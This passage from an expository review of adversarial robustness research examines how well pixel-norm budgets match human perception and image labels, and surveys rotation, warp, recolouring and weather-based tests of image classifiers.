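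Pixel norms did not predict when people noticed changes to the panda. People noticed a red change to 288 scattered pixels at a median of 57.5 steps, but when the same number of altered values covered all three colours of 96 pixels, they noticed it at 31. They noticed a change to a large central square at 6 steps and a change to the entire picture at 9.5. For any finite p above zero, the norm predicts that the entire picture should have needed fewer steps, because more values changed. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur. The l_0 norm fails because it ignores how far values move, and people did not see even changes that covered the whole picture until the changes were strong enough.

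### Which measure came closest

A measure that fails an exact test might still be a useful approximation. In the later version of the study, Sen and colleagues took the median stopping point in each of ten directions, measured its distance from the original, and divided the largest distance by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
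| l_1 | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| l_2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| l_3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| l_infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| SSIM (as 1 − SSIM) | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Inception V3 features (l_2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The l_3 norm did best on the macaw and the cat, but l_infinity did slightly better on the panda. By the earlier version's criterion, the spread of the stopping distances, l_3 fitted best overall.

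The ratios are enormous largely because two of the directions each change a single value. About half of the participants never noticed those changes, and the medians in the table leave out everyone who gave up. But the norms also fail to match what people notice when the changes are larger. On the macaw, the median l_2 distance at which people noticed a change was 1,049 for projected gradient descent and 4,402 for a change to the whole picture. On the cat, people noticed a small rectangle at 35 steps and a larger one at 12, although equal steps give the same l_infinity distance whatever the area.

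The size of the changed area helps explain why l_3 did best. If eight times as many values change by the same amount, the l_1 distance is multiplied by 8, the l_2 distance by 2.8 and the l_3 distance by 2, while the l_infinity distance stays the same. People tend to notice larger areas sooner, but this effect grows much more slowly than the area, and l_3 comes closest to matching this.

Vision researchers have found similar exponents in another setting. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (To, Lovell and colleagues, 2008) asked people to rate how different two photographs looked when, for example, an object had changed colour, moved, or done both. The rating for both changes together was close to an l_p sum of the two separate ratings with p = 2.84, so two changes rated 20 each would combine to about 25.5 rather than 40. This makes an exponent near 3 less surprising, but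 it doesn't validate l_3 on pixels, because the study combined people's ratings of recognisable changes, which already reflected what the pictures showed.

The three alternatives to pixel norms all did worse than l_3. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one collection of values into another. Sen and colleagues computed it between histograms of the images' values, which discard pixel positions even more thoroughly than a norm does, so shuffling the pixels of only one image would leave the distance unchanged. SSIM compares local patterns, but on the panda image, people first noticed changes to the whole picture at a very different SSIM score than changes made by the fast gradient sign method.

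For the network features, the researchers measured distances between images using the 2,048 numbers in the last internal layer of Inception V3. On the macaw, the median distance at the stopping point was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. This was a hard test, because projected gradient descent had been set up to disturb that same network. The choice of layer may also have hurt the result. Berardino and colleagues found that the early layers of another network, VGG16, were better than its deep layers at predicting what people notice. The poor result for Inception V3 is therefore weak evidence about distances that use earlier layers or are trained on human judgements.

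### What noticing means for a test

People noticed the fast gradient sign change to the panda at 4 steps, half the common l_infinity budget of 8. More recent attacks also differ in visibility at the same budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attack methods, all with a budget of 16. The researchers told them that half of the images had been altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half of the images, these figures compare the methods but don't measure how often people would spot an altered image unprompted.

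Sen and colleagues used three photographs in their experiment, which is enough to disprove a rule that is supposed to hold for every image but not to show that l_3 is the best approximation in general. The participants also knew to expect a change and could look back at the original, so they probably noticed more than someone who saw only the altered picture would.

More importantly for testers, nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed. The panda image still showed a panda when its noise became visible at 4 steps. To find out when a change makes the assumed label wrong, testers need studies in which people relabel altered images.

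An image doesn't need relabelling if people can't see the change. When Sen and colleagues altered a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels in the middle of the cat photograph, people typically noticed nothing until the change reached 35 steps, but Inception V3 changed its answer from "cat" to "lynx" at 20 steps. Between 20 and 35 steps, the network gave a different answer to a photograph that looked unaltered. A test with the usual budget of 8 steps would have missed this fault.

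## Small pixel changes that alter what an image shows

Researchers who use norm-bounded tests assume that every image within a set pixel distance of the original has the same label. They can check this by showing altered images to people who haven't seen the originals and asking what the images show. People often give an answer that doesn't match the original label, though how often depends on the distance allowed and how the researchers altered the images.

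### Changes made to mislead people

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three online studies, one each for l_0, l_2 and l_infinity. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. In every study, one group saw unaltered images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and another saw the same images after an ordinary attack had altered them to fool a neural network. A third group saw versions that the researchers had altered by about the same amount to fool both the network and people.

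For the l_0 study, a team member altered 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible while checking the network's answers. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary attack. For the photographs, the researchers ran gradient-based attacks at a fixed distance, steering the ordinary versions towards a high SSIM score and the misleading versions towards a low one.

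| Study | Size of change | Accuracy on unaltered images | On ordinary attacks | On images made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People read only 3% of the handmade digits as the original digit, which is worse than guessing. They were nearly as confident as people who saw unaltered digits, so the edits had evidently turned most of the digits into different ones. With the misleading photographs, average confidence fell from above 4.3 to about 3 on a five-point scale, so many of those images had probably become hard to recognise rather than clearly showing something else.

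The budgets for the photographs were large. A change of 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A change with an l_2 length of 6, spread evenly, moves each of the 3,072 values by about 28 steps. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might be safe, and that earlier attacks may well have preserved the labels, since attack tools don't normally look for images that mislead people. Their results show that some images within these budgets are invalid tests, but don't measure how often a tester's tools would produce one.

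### Digits that change within the usual budget

Tramèr and colleagues searched for changed digits inside the usual l_infinity ball for MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, and inside a larger one of 0.4. Their program altered each digit in four steps:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and the training digits that have other labels.
2. Rotate the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and shear and resize them to line them up with the 8. These adjustments rarely affect which digit an image shows.
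3. Choose the closest of the adjusted digits, for example a 3. (For l_infinity, the researchers allowed only pairs that gave convincing results, such as a 1 with a 7 or a 4.)
4. Move each pixel of the 8 towards the matching pixel of the 3, by no more than the budget.

For l_0, the program instead grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried changing combinations of clusters. It used a generator trained on digits to help choose the combination that looked most like the new digit. Successful changes altered about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit on changes.

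Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so their judgement is a reliable standard. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit agreed on a new label.

| Change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| l_0, automated | 55% |
| l_infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
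| l_infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| l_infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these figures may be too high. For the l_0 changes, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 out of 100. An earlier version, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), has the same percentages in its table, but its text reports 48 new labels for l_0 and 14 for l_infinity at 0.3. The higher figures may include digits whose most common label changed without reaching 70% agreement. Even 14% shows that the usual MNIST budget allows changes that alter what some digits show, and a more thorough search would probably find more of them.

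The jump from 0.3 to 0.4 makes sense because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. With a budget of 0.3, a white stroke can fade only to 0.7 and a new stroke on a black background can reach only 0.3, so the old stroke still stands out. With 0.4, they can reach 0.6 and 0.4, which are similar greys. A budget of 0.5 could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

### A correct proof about the wrong labels

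Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the altered digits that people had relabelled. With a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits, while a network adversarially trained with that budget agreed on none. This comparison rests on about 21 digits and depends on the choice of undefended network, since the one that Jacobsen and colleagues used also agreed on none. Better evidence comes from networks trained in the same way with budgets between 0 and 0.4, which agreed with people less often as the training budget increased.

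Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of how a network can gain robustness by discarding information. Suppose a program turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before passing the image to a network. Most small changes then have no effect, which makes the classifier very robust in l_infinity. But the program also deletes a grey stroke with a value of 0.49, which people can see, so a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become identical.

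A network certified to withstand small pixel changes can still miss a change in what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any l_infinity change of up to 0.4. They gave it all 100 of the digits they had altered automatically within that limit, including those that people still read as the original digit. The network gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

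The proof is still correct. Write f for the network and y for the original label of an image x. For each certified image, the proof establishes that

f(x') = y whenever ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

A robustness certificate doesn't establish that y is the correct label for x'. That requires a separate assumption, O(x') = y, which is false for many of the altered digits. If a certified ball contains a different digit, the network is guaranteed to get that digit wrong. People gave a new label to 37% of the digits altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand, so always repeating the original label would match their answers 63% and 12% of the time. The network's agreement with people is almost exactly the same.

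A network can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so images like their altered digits hardly ever appear in the dataset. A network can therefore rely on patterns that fit the dataset but don't define the digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and remains so under noise of 0.4, but an 8 drawn with a thin pen has fewer bright pixels.

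They prove that this can happen in a simplified task. The correct label depends on the sign of one number, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second number, +1 or −1, has little to do with the label in general, but in a tidied-up dataset it nearly always has the same sign as the first. If training allows changes of up to 0.99, an attacker can reverse the sign of the first number but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second number then gets an almost perfect robustness score. But if an attacker reverses the sign of the first number, the correct label changes and the classifier's prediction stays the same.

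Training a network on more varied digits should make such shortcuts less useful. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks' labels matched people's labels more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still matched them less often than an undefended network did.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes also protects against large changes that leave a model's answer the same. The digit experiments suggest that, at least inside the norm ball, robustness training can make this kind of failure more common.

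### Trading one error for another

Both kinds of error can occur because pixel distance is not aligned with image labels. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different recognisable label. If a network learns to keep its answer for all changes up to a budget larger than ε*(x), it will make an invariance error on the changed image, keeping its answer although the label has changed. With a smaller budget, it may still make sensitivity errors, changing its answer on images farther away that have the same label as x.

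Tramèr and colleagues use ImageNet photographs to show that a small pixel change can alter what an image shows. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in l_2 distance, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changes it by 22. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A good classifier would respond to the fruit and ignore the noise, but no l_2 budget tests for both. Under a budget of 22, the classifier must keep answering "hermit crab" when the picture shows a strawberry, while a smaller budget leaves noise of that size untested.

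In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, replacing a tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry gave a smaller pixel distance (23.2) than a nearly imperceptible change did (24.3). They concede that the correct label of the altered photograph is ambiguous, because it contains two objects.

All of these changes are at least six times the usual l_2 limit of 3 for ImageNet, but a small object can disappear within that limit. Erasing an object that differs from its background by 0.3 in every colour value changes the image by an l_2 distance of 3 if the object covers 100 values, or about 33 pixels. A distant bird or traffic light could easily be that small.

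Testing for only one kind of error can also miss the other completely. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier predicts which sphere a point is on from its distance to the centre, but ignores 10 of the 500 dimensions when computing that distance. It is nearly always right on ordinary test points.

An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored dimensions. The classifier then underestimates the point's distance from the center and labels it "inner", which is a sensitivity error. The attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and lengthen it in the ignored dimensions until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner", which is an invariance error. A tester who looked only for changed labels would find no errors around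 any point on the inner sphere.

### Photographs that people see differently

Someone made the fruit pictures by deliberately replacing an object. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether ordinary gradient-based attacks could also change what people see. They used projected gradient descent to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal, including dogs, frogs, crabs and insects. Some attacks targeted an ordinary network and others adversarially trained versions of it. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine categories.

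With an l_2 budget of 30, attacks on a network trained with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attacks targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. At the same budget, attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and blending in a real photograph from the target category didn't work either. The direction of a change therefore mattered far more than its length.

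The brief viewing time doesn't seem to explain the results, because people's answers changed little when it varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds. However, people had to choose one of the nine animals even if they couldn't recognise any, so the 90% figure may include pictures that had merely become unclear. The 60% figure is harder to explain by unclear pictures, because people chose the specific animal that the attack targeted.

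A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it is ten times the usual test budget. It is enough to change every pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. The effect was much weaker with smaller budgets. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that targeted attacks first reached a 10% success rate at a budget of about 9 when they used the network trained with a budget of 3, and at about 11 when they used a network trained with a budget of 10. At the usual test budget of 3, targeted attacks therefore succeeded less than 10% of the time.

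### Invalid images in a standard benchmark

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at the usual budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is standard in routine evaluations. Their best network classified 73.71% of the attacked images correctly and misclassified the other 2,629. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, labelled these 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

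The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. Some of these images had gained features of birds, deer or dogs. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

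When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid test images, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. More than a quarter of its recorded failures had therefore come from invalid images.

They also estimate that people would misread about 10% of the 10,000 attacked images, for an average accuracy of 90.46%. This assumes that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right. The raters also misread some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all of the errors. Their average accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions, a difference of about 660 images. The attack therefore accounts for mistakes on closer to 7% of the 10,000 images, about the same share as the 727 invalid ones.

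Neither percentage applies to norm-bounded tests in general, because the raters saw only images that had fooled a strong, adversarially trained network. Attacks on weaker networks would probably produce fewer invalid images, since Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people much more than attacks on ordinary ones. Randomly chosen points in the norm ball would probably produce fewer still. The study also used only three human raters, all from the team that ran it.

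The selection may also hide errors. Nobody relabelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network had apparently classified correctly. If the attack changed what any of them showed, the network made an invariance error that the benchmark counted as a success.

Bartoldson and colleagues began the human study because their networks seemed to be heading for a limit. They had trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificially generated data, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect training images, one of these is

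loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of settings in the network and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted value of E was 0.48, which the researchers convert to an accuracy of about 90%. They attribute this predicted ceiling, which is close to their estimate of human accuracy, to invalid images.

How closely the numbers match depends partly on the choice of formula. Another of their formulas gave a value of 0.52 for E, which converts to about 87% by the same method. The prediction also extends far beyond any network they trained. They estimate that reaching human accuracy would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, while all their experiments together used a little over 10^22. Invalid images would produce a ceiling, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether they are the reason for this one.

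### Later evidence and a dispute

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect at 8/255 with a different defence, which combines predictions from many layers of a network and from several versions of the image at different resolutions. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled this defence and offered a few labels to choose from. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This fits the results of Bartoldson and colleagues, but two selected images shown at a lecture are only anecdotal evidence.

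Fort wrote the note mainly to dispute an attack that had apparently reduced the defence's accuracy to near zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each with a budget of 8/255. Each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The researchers who made the attack acknowledged the mistake. The excess noise was plainly visible, so a person looking at the images could have noticed the error.

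In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255, on images that don't come from a norm ball. They searched a generator's latent space for images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, and collected 1,008. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers.

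Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. This is largely a result of the design. The two networks gave opposite answers to each image, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice and their average agreement had to be 50%. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in creating the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robustness within a norm ball therefore doesn't ensure that a network will divide images into categories as people do.

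### Choosing a budget

A small budget avoids most of these invalid tests but reduces coverage. Sharif and colleagues note that a budget low enough to keep people from being misled might also stop attacks from finding genuine faults.

No single pixel-distance budget suits every digit, because Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into one another than others. A budget that is safe for testing an ordinary network may also be too large for a robust one, because attacks on robust networks are more likely to change what people see in the image.

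In a study by Sen and colleagues, Inception V3 misclassified a cat as a lynx. An l_infinity budget of 8/255 misses this fault, and a tester would have to raise it to 20/255 to include it. But Tramèr and colleagues cite an example in which a change of only 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. The larger budget would therefore include both the fault and an image whose correct label is disputable.

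## Large pixel changes that leave the meaning intact

Norm-bounded tests also leave out many images whose correct label has not changed. The easiest to produce come from changes that a person can name and write as a short program, such as rotating a picture, shifting its colours, blurring it or adding fog. The tester then limits the change in units that suit it, such as degrees of rotation, instead of pixel distance.

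A mildly altered digit, like the shifted stripes, can fall far outside the usual perturbation budgets. An idealised handwritten 1 might be a white bar 3 pixels wide and 20 tall on a black background. Moving it sideways by 3 pixels switches 120 pixels between black and white. The l_infinity distance is 1, and the l_2 distance is √120, or about 11, nearly four times the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST.

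### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested networks on images that they had rotated and shifted. Three numbers describe each change: an angle θ, a sideways shift a and a vertical shift b. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

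The new positions rarely line up with the pixel grid, so the program blends neighbouring values, and it fills any empty space with black.

The researchers allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose these limits to keep the images visually similar to the originals, though the larger changes are easy to see. They didn't ask people to label the results.

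With only three numbers to vary, a tester can try a grid of settings. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. The last column below counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every setting.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | One random change | All 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
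| MNIST, adversarial (l_infinity) | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (l_infinity) | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Rotating or shifting a picture can push part of an object out of the frame, which might explain some of the errors. To check this, the researchers trained new networks on images with an added black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content doesn't explain the failures.

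Adversarial training within a norm ball made the MNIST network much less accurate on shifted and rotated digits, mostly because of the shifts. With shifts alone, worst-case accuracy was 89.8% for the standard network and 34.1% for the adversarially trained one. With rotations alone, both scored just over 70%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy against combined shifts and rotations from 2.8% to only 6.0%. The researchers did not test an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

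Gradient-based search works well inside a norm ball but performed badly at finding rotations and shifts that fool the network. After 200 steps, the standard CIFAR-10 network still appeared to have an accuracy of 62.7%, while trying ten random rotations and shifts per image reduced it to 20.1%. The network's loss rises and falls many times as the angle and position change, so the search tends to stop at a local maximum. A tester who relied on gradients would therefore greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

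Training on rotated and shifted images helps more. When Engstrom and colleagues applied random changes during training, worst-case accuracy rose to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. When they instead tried ten random changes on each training image and used the one with the highest loss, accuracy rose to 97.3%, 69.2% and 52.8%.

### Warping and recolouring

A warp moves different parts of a picture by different amounts. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) gave every pixel its own displacement and searched for displacements that would fool a network. Instead of a norm on pixel values, they used a penalty that sums the differences in movement between neighbouring pixels. The search therefore favours smooth warps, and shifting the whole picture adds no penalty because all the pixels move together.

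These warps fooled ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at least 98.8% of the time. When 93 people saw warped photographs beside the originals for two seconds and chose the more realistic picture, they chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Adversarially trained networks misclassified between 28% and 50% of the warped images. Xiao and colleagues appear to have designed these images to fool ordinary networks and then reused them on the trained ones. Their pixel attacks fooled the trained CIFAR-10 networks at most 23% of the time, whereas the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54% of images when attacked directly. Warps designed for the trained networks would probably have fooled them more often, so the results probably overstate the benefit of norm-based training.

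Colour changes can be large in every pixel without moving any outlines. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (strength of colour) and value (brightness). They added one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and left the value unchanged. This can turn a pure red pixel pure green, which is the largest possible change in l_infinity distance.

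Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 random colour shifts per image, starting with small changes in saturation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7% for an ordinary network, and from 87.3% to 8.4% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A network trained on images with shifted colours was still 69.1% accurate. The researchers judged the objects recognisable but didn't test whether other people could recognise them.

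Shifting every hue in a picture by the same amount can easily turn the sky green. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried to choose more plausible colours. They used a network that colours grey photographs with the help of hints about the colour at particular points, and adjusted the hints until a classifier made a chosen mistake. To keep the result natural, they took hints from the original photograph in areas where the colouring network was confident, such as a grey road. They left objects that could plausibly be many colours, such as umbrellas, freer to change.

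In a user study, people saw an altered photograph and its original for three seconds and picked the one that looked more realistic. A score of 0.5 means people chose the altered version half the time.

| Change | l_infinity | l_2 (rescaled) | Preference for the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixel attack | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| The same attack, enlarged | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.332 |
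| Recolouring, more areas guided | 0.425 | 0.059 | 0.476 |
| Recolouring, fewer areas guided | 0.489 | 0.098 | 0.437 |

Enlarging the pixel attack reduced the score much more than loosening the recolouring did, but the two drops aren't directly comparable because the pixel attack became almost seven times as large in l_infinity, while the recolouring grew by only 15%. Comparing the enlarged attack with the looser recolouring is more informative. The recolouring was larger in l_infinity and only slightly smaller in l_2, yet people preferred it considerably more often.

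A later study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), found that people can spot recolouring quite easily. Its 346 participants rated photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Images recoloured with Bhattad and colleagues' method averaged −1.67, while the real photographs in the same experiment averaged +0.92. Images with shifted hue and saturation averaged −1.06. The participants had passed a colour-vision test and read an explanation that mentioned colour changes, so they knew what to look for. The images also had to fool an adversarially trained network, which may have required stronger colours than in the earlier study.

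The raters in both studies judged how realistic the images were but did not label them, so a tester can't infer from the low ratings how many images are invalid. A bus in an implausible colour is still a valid test if people label it a bus.

### Blur, fog and snow

Blurring replaces each pixel value with an average of the values around it. This hardly changes a blank wall but changes sharp edges a lot. Averaging over squares of 3 by 3 pixels changes the values beside a straight edge between black and white by a third of the full range. That is more than five times the usual l_infinity budget for ImageNet, although the blur would be mild in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

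In its simplest form, fog mixes every value x with white:

x' = (1 − a)x + a

The density a runs from 0 for clear air to 1 for a completely white picture. At a density of 0.2, a black pixel changes from 0 to 0.2, which is more than three times the same budget.

Testers can apply such changes at random or search for the most damaging version. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of test images, applies random corruptions such as blur, noise and fog at several strengths. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) searched for worst cases. Their program adjusts how fog varies across the picture, or the brightness and direction of snowflakes, to cause an error. They found that light snow chosen this way exposed more errors than heavy random snow. This is useful for testing because light snow hides less of the object, so the assumed label is more likely to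 remain correct.

### When norm-based training helps

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well networks withstand changes they weren't trained on. The changes include fog, snow, smooth warping, a patterned noise, changes to the frequencies that JPEG files store, and pixel changes limited in l_1 distance. For each kind of change, they tested networks at six strengths and divided each network's accuracy by the best accuracy achieved by training against that change. A score of 100 means the network did as well as the specially trained ones.

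On a 100-class version of ImageNet, training on l_2-bounded changes raised the average score across six tests from 14.0 to 50.7. The training allowed large changes, with an l_2 norm of up to about 9.4 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. The average probably overstates how far the benefit extends, because one of the six tests is itself norm-bounded. But scores also rose substantially for warping, snow and patterned noise, though not for fog.

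Training on l_infinity changes helped too, but only up to a point:

| Training budget (steps out of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against l_infinity changes | Average score on the six other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A tester who measured only robustness to l_infinity changes would choose the network trained with a budget of 16. That network does worse on the other changes than a network trained with a budget of 4, and it is less accurate on unaltered photographs.

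An l_2-trained network seemed to resist small warps, but this protection disappeared as the warps grew. This may partly explain why norm-based training did so little against rotations of up to 30 degrees, which move the outer parts of a picture a long way.

Results from Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the scale of the pattern matters too. They recoloured photographs or added texture from other images, designing both changes to fool one network, then tested the results on an ordinary ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training cut the error rate on textured images from 11–22% to 2–7%. It didn't consistently help with recoloured images, where the error rate was 7–17% without the training and 10–19% with it. The added texture is fine-grained, like much of the pixel noise used in adversarial training, while recolouring covers broad areas smoothly. Fog is also smooth,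 which fits its poor result in the benchmark, though two cases are not enough to establish a rule.

Fazlija and colleagues tested recolouring on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l_infinity budget of 4/255, using 2,966 photographs that the network classified correctly. Hue and saturation shifts fooled the network on 14% of the photographs, and the method from Bhattad and colleagues fooled it on 31%. A third method, which colours each region using a collection of realistic scenes, fooled it on 92%, but people found its results the least convincing.

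Kaufmann and colleagues later expanded the benchmark, still under the title *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019), to nineteen kinds of change outside the l_p norms. They concluded that robustness to unforeseen changes differs from what existing measures capture.

CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, can classify a photograph by choosing the description that best matches it, such as "a photo of a cat". Researchers have trained some versions of CLIP further to resist small pixel changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models, including standard CLIP and these robust versions. The robust versions did about as well as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but worse in most tests of natural variation.

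One of these tests was ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. People classify them correctly about 90% of the time. Robust CLIP scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects carrying misleading written labels, below standard CLIP on both. SigLIP2, a different family of models, did best overall, and Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason.

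The audit shows that a model can become more robust inside a norm ball while becoming less reliable on photographs that people recognise easily. It doesn't show that resistance to pixel changes caused the lower scores, because any further training can erode some of what a model learned earlier, and Jia and colleagues note that this kind of training can weaken performance on other tasks.

### Choosing the limits of a named change

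Named changes such as rotation and fog can also produce invalid tests. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, and enough fog hides any object. Borji acknowledges that people also fail on extreme rotations, scalings and blurs. He proposes plotting accuracy against the strength of a change, for both people and networks, instead of testing at a single strength. A tester could then set the limit where people start to make mistakes. Kang and colleagues set a rougher limit. They stopped increasing the strength of a change when the images began to confuse people, or when even a network trained against that change fell below 25% accuracy.

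A limit in degrees or pixels is easier to understand than an l_2 distance, but it still doesn't account for what the picture shows. A blur that leaves a large dog recognisable can erase a distant bird. The right limit also depends on the task, as it does with pixel budgets. A hue shift that doesn't matter when identifying a bus can change the correct answer when sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

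Someone also has to think of each change before testing it. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that their network trained on shifted colours is probably still vulnerable to other changes that preserve meaning. Combining several changes covers more images, but many ordinary differences between photographs have no simple formula. Rotating a photograph of a dog on a lawn turns the whole image, so it can't show the same dog lying down or facing away from the camera. A tester needs new photographs or an image generator for that.

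## Faults that norm-bounded tests cannot reach

A network can classify images correctly by relying on a feature that merely correlates with the class, which researchers call a spurious feature or a shortcut. For example, if most palaces in the training photographs stand under a clear sky and most castles under clouds, the network may learn to tell the two apart by the sky. It will then seem accurate until it is shown a palace under clouds. Another example is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST. Dunn and colleagues built their generator-based method partly to find faults of this kind, and they argue that norm-bounded tests cannot find them.

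### Why small changes miss a visible shortcut

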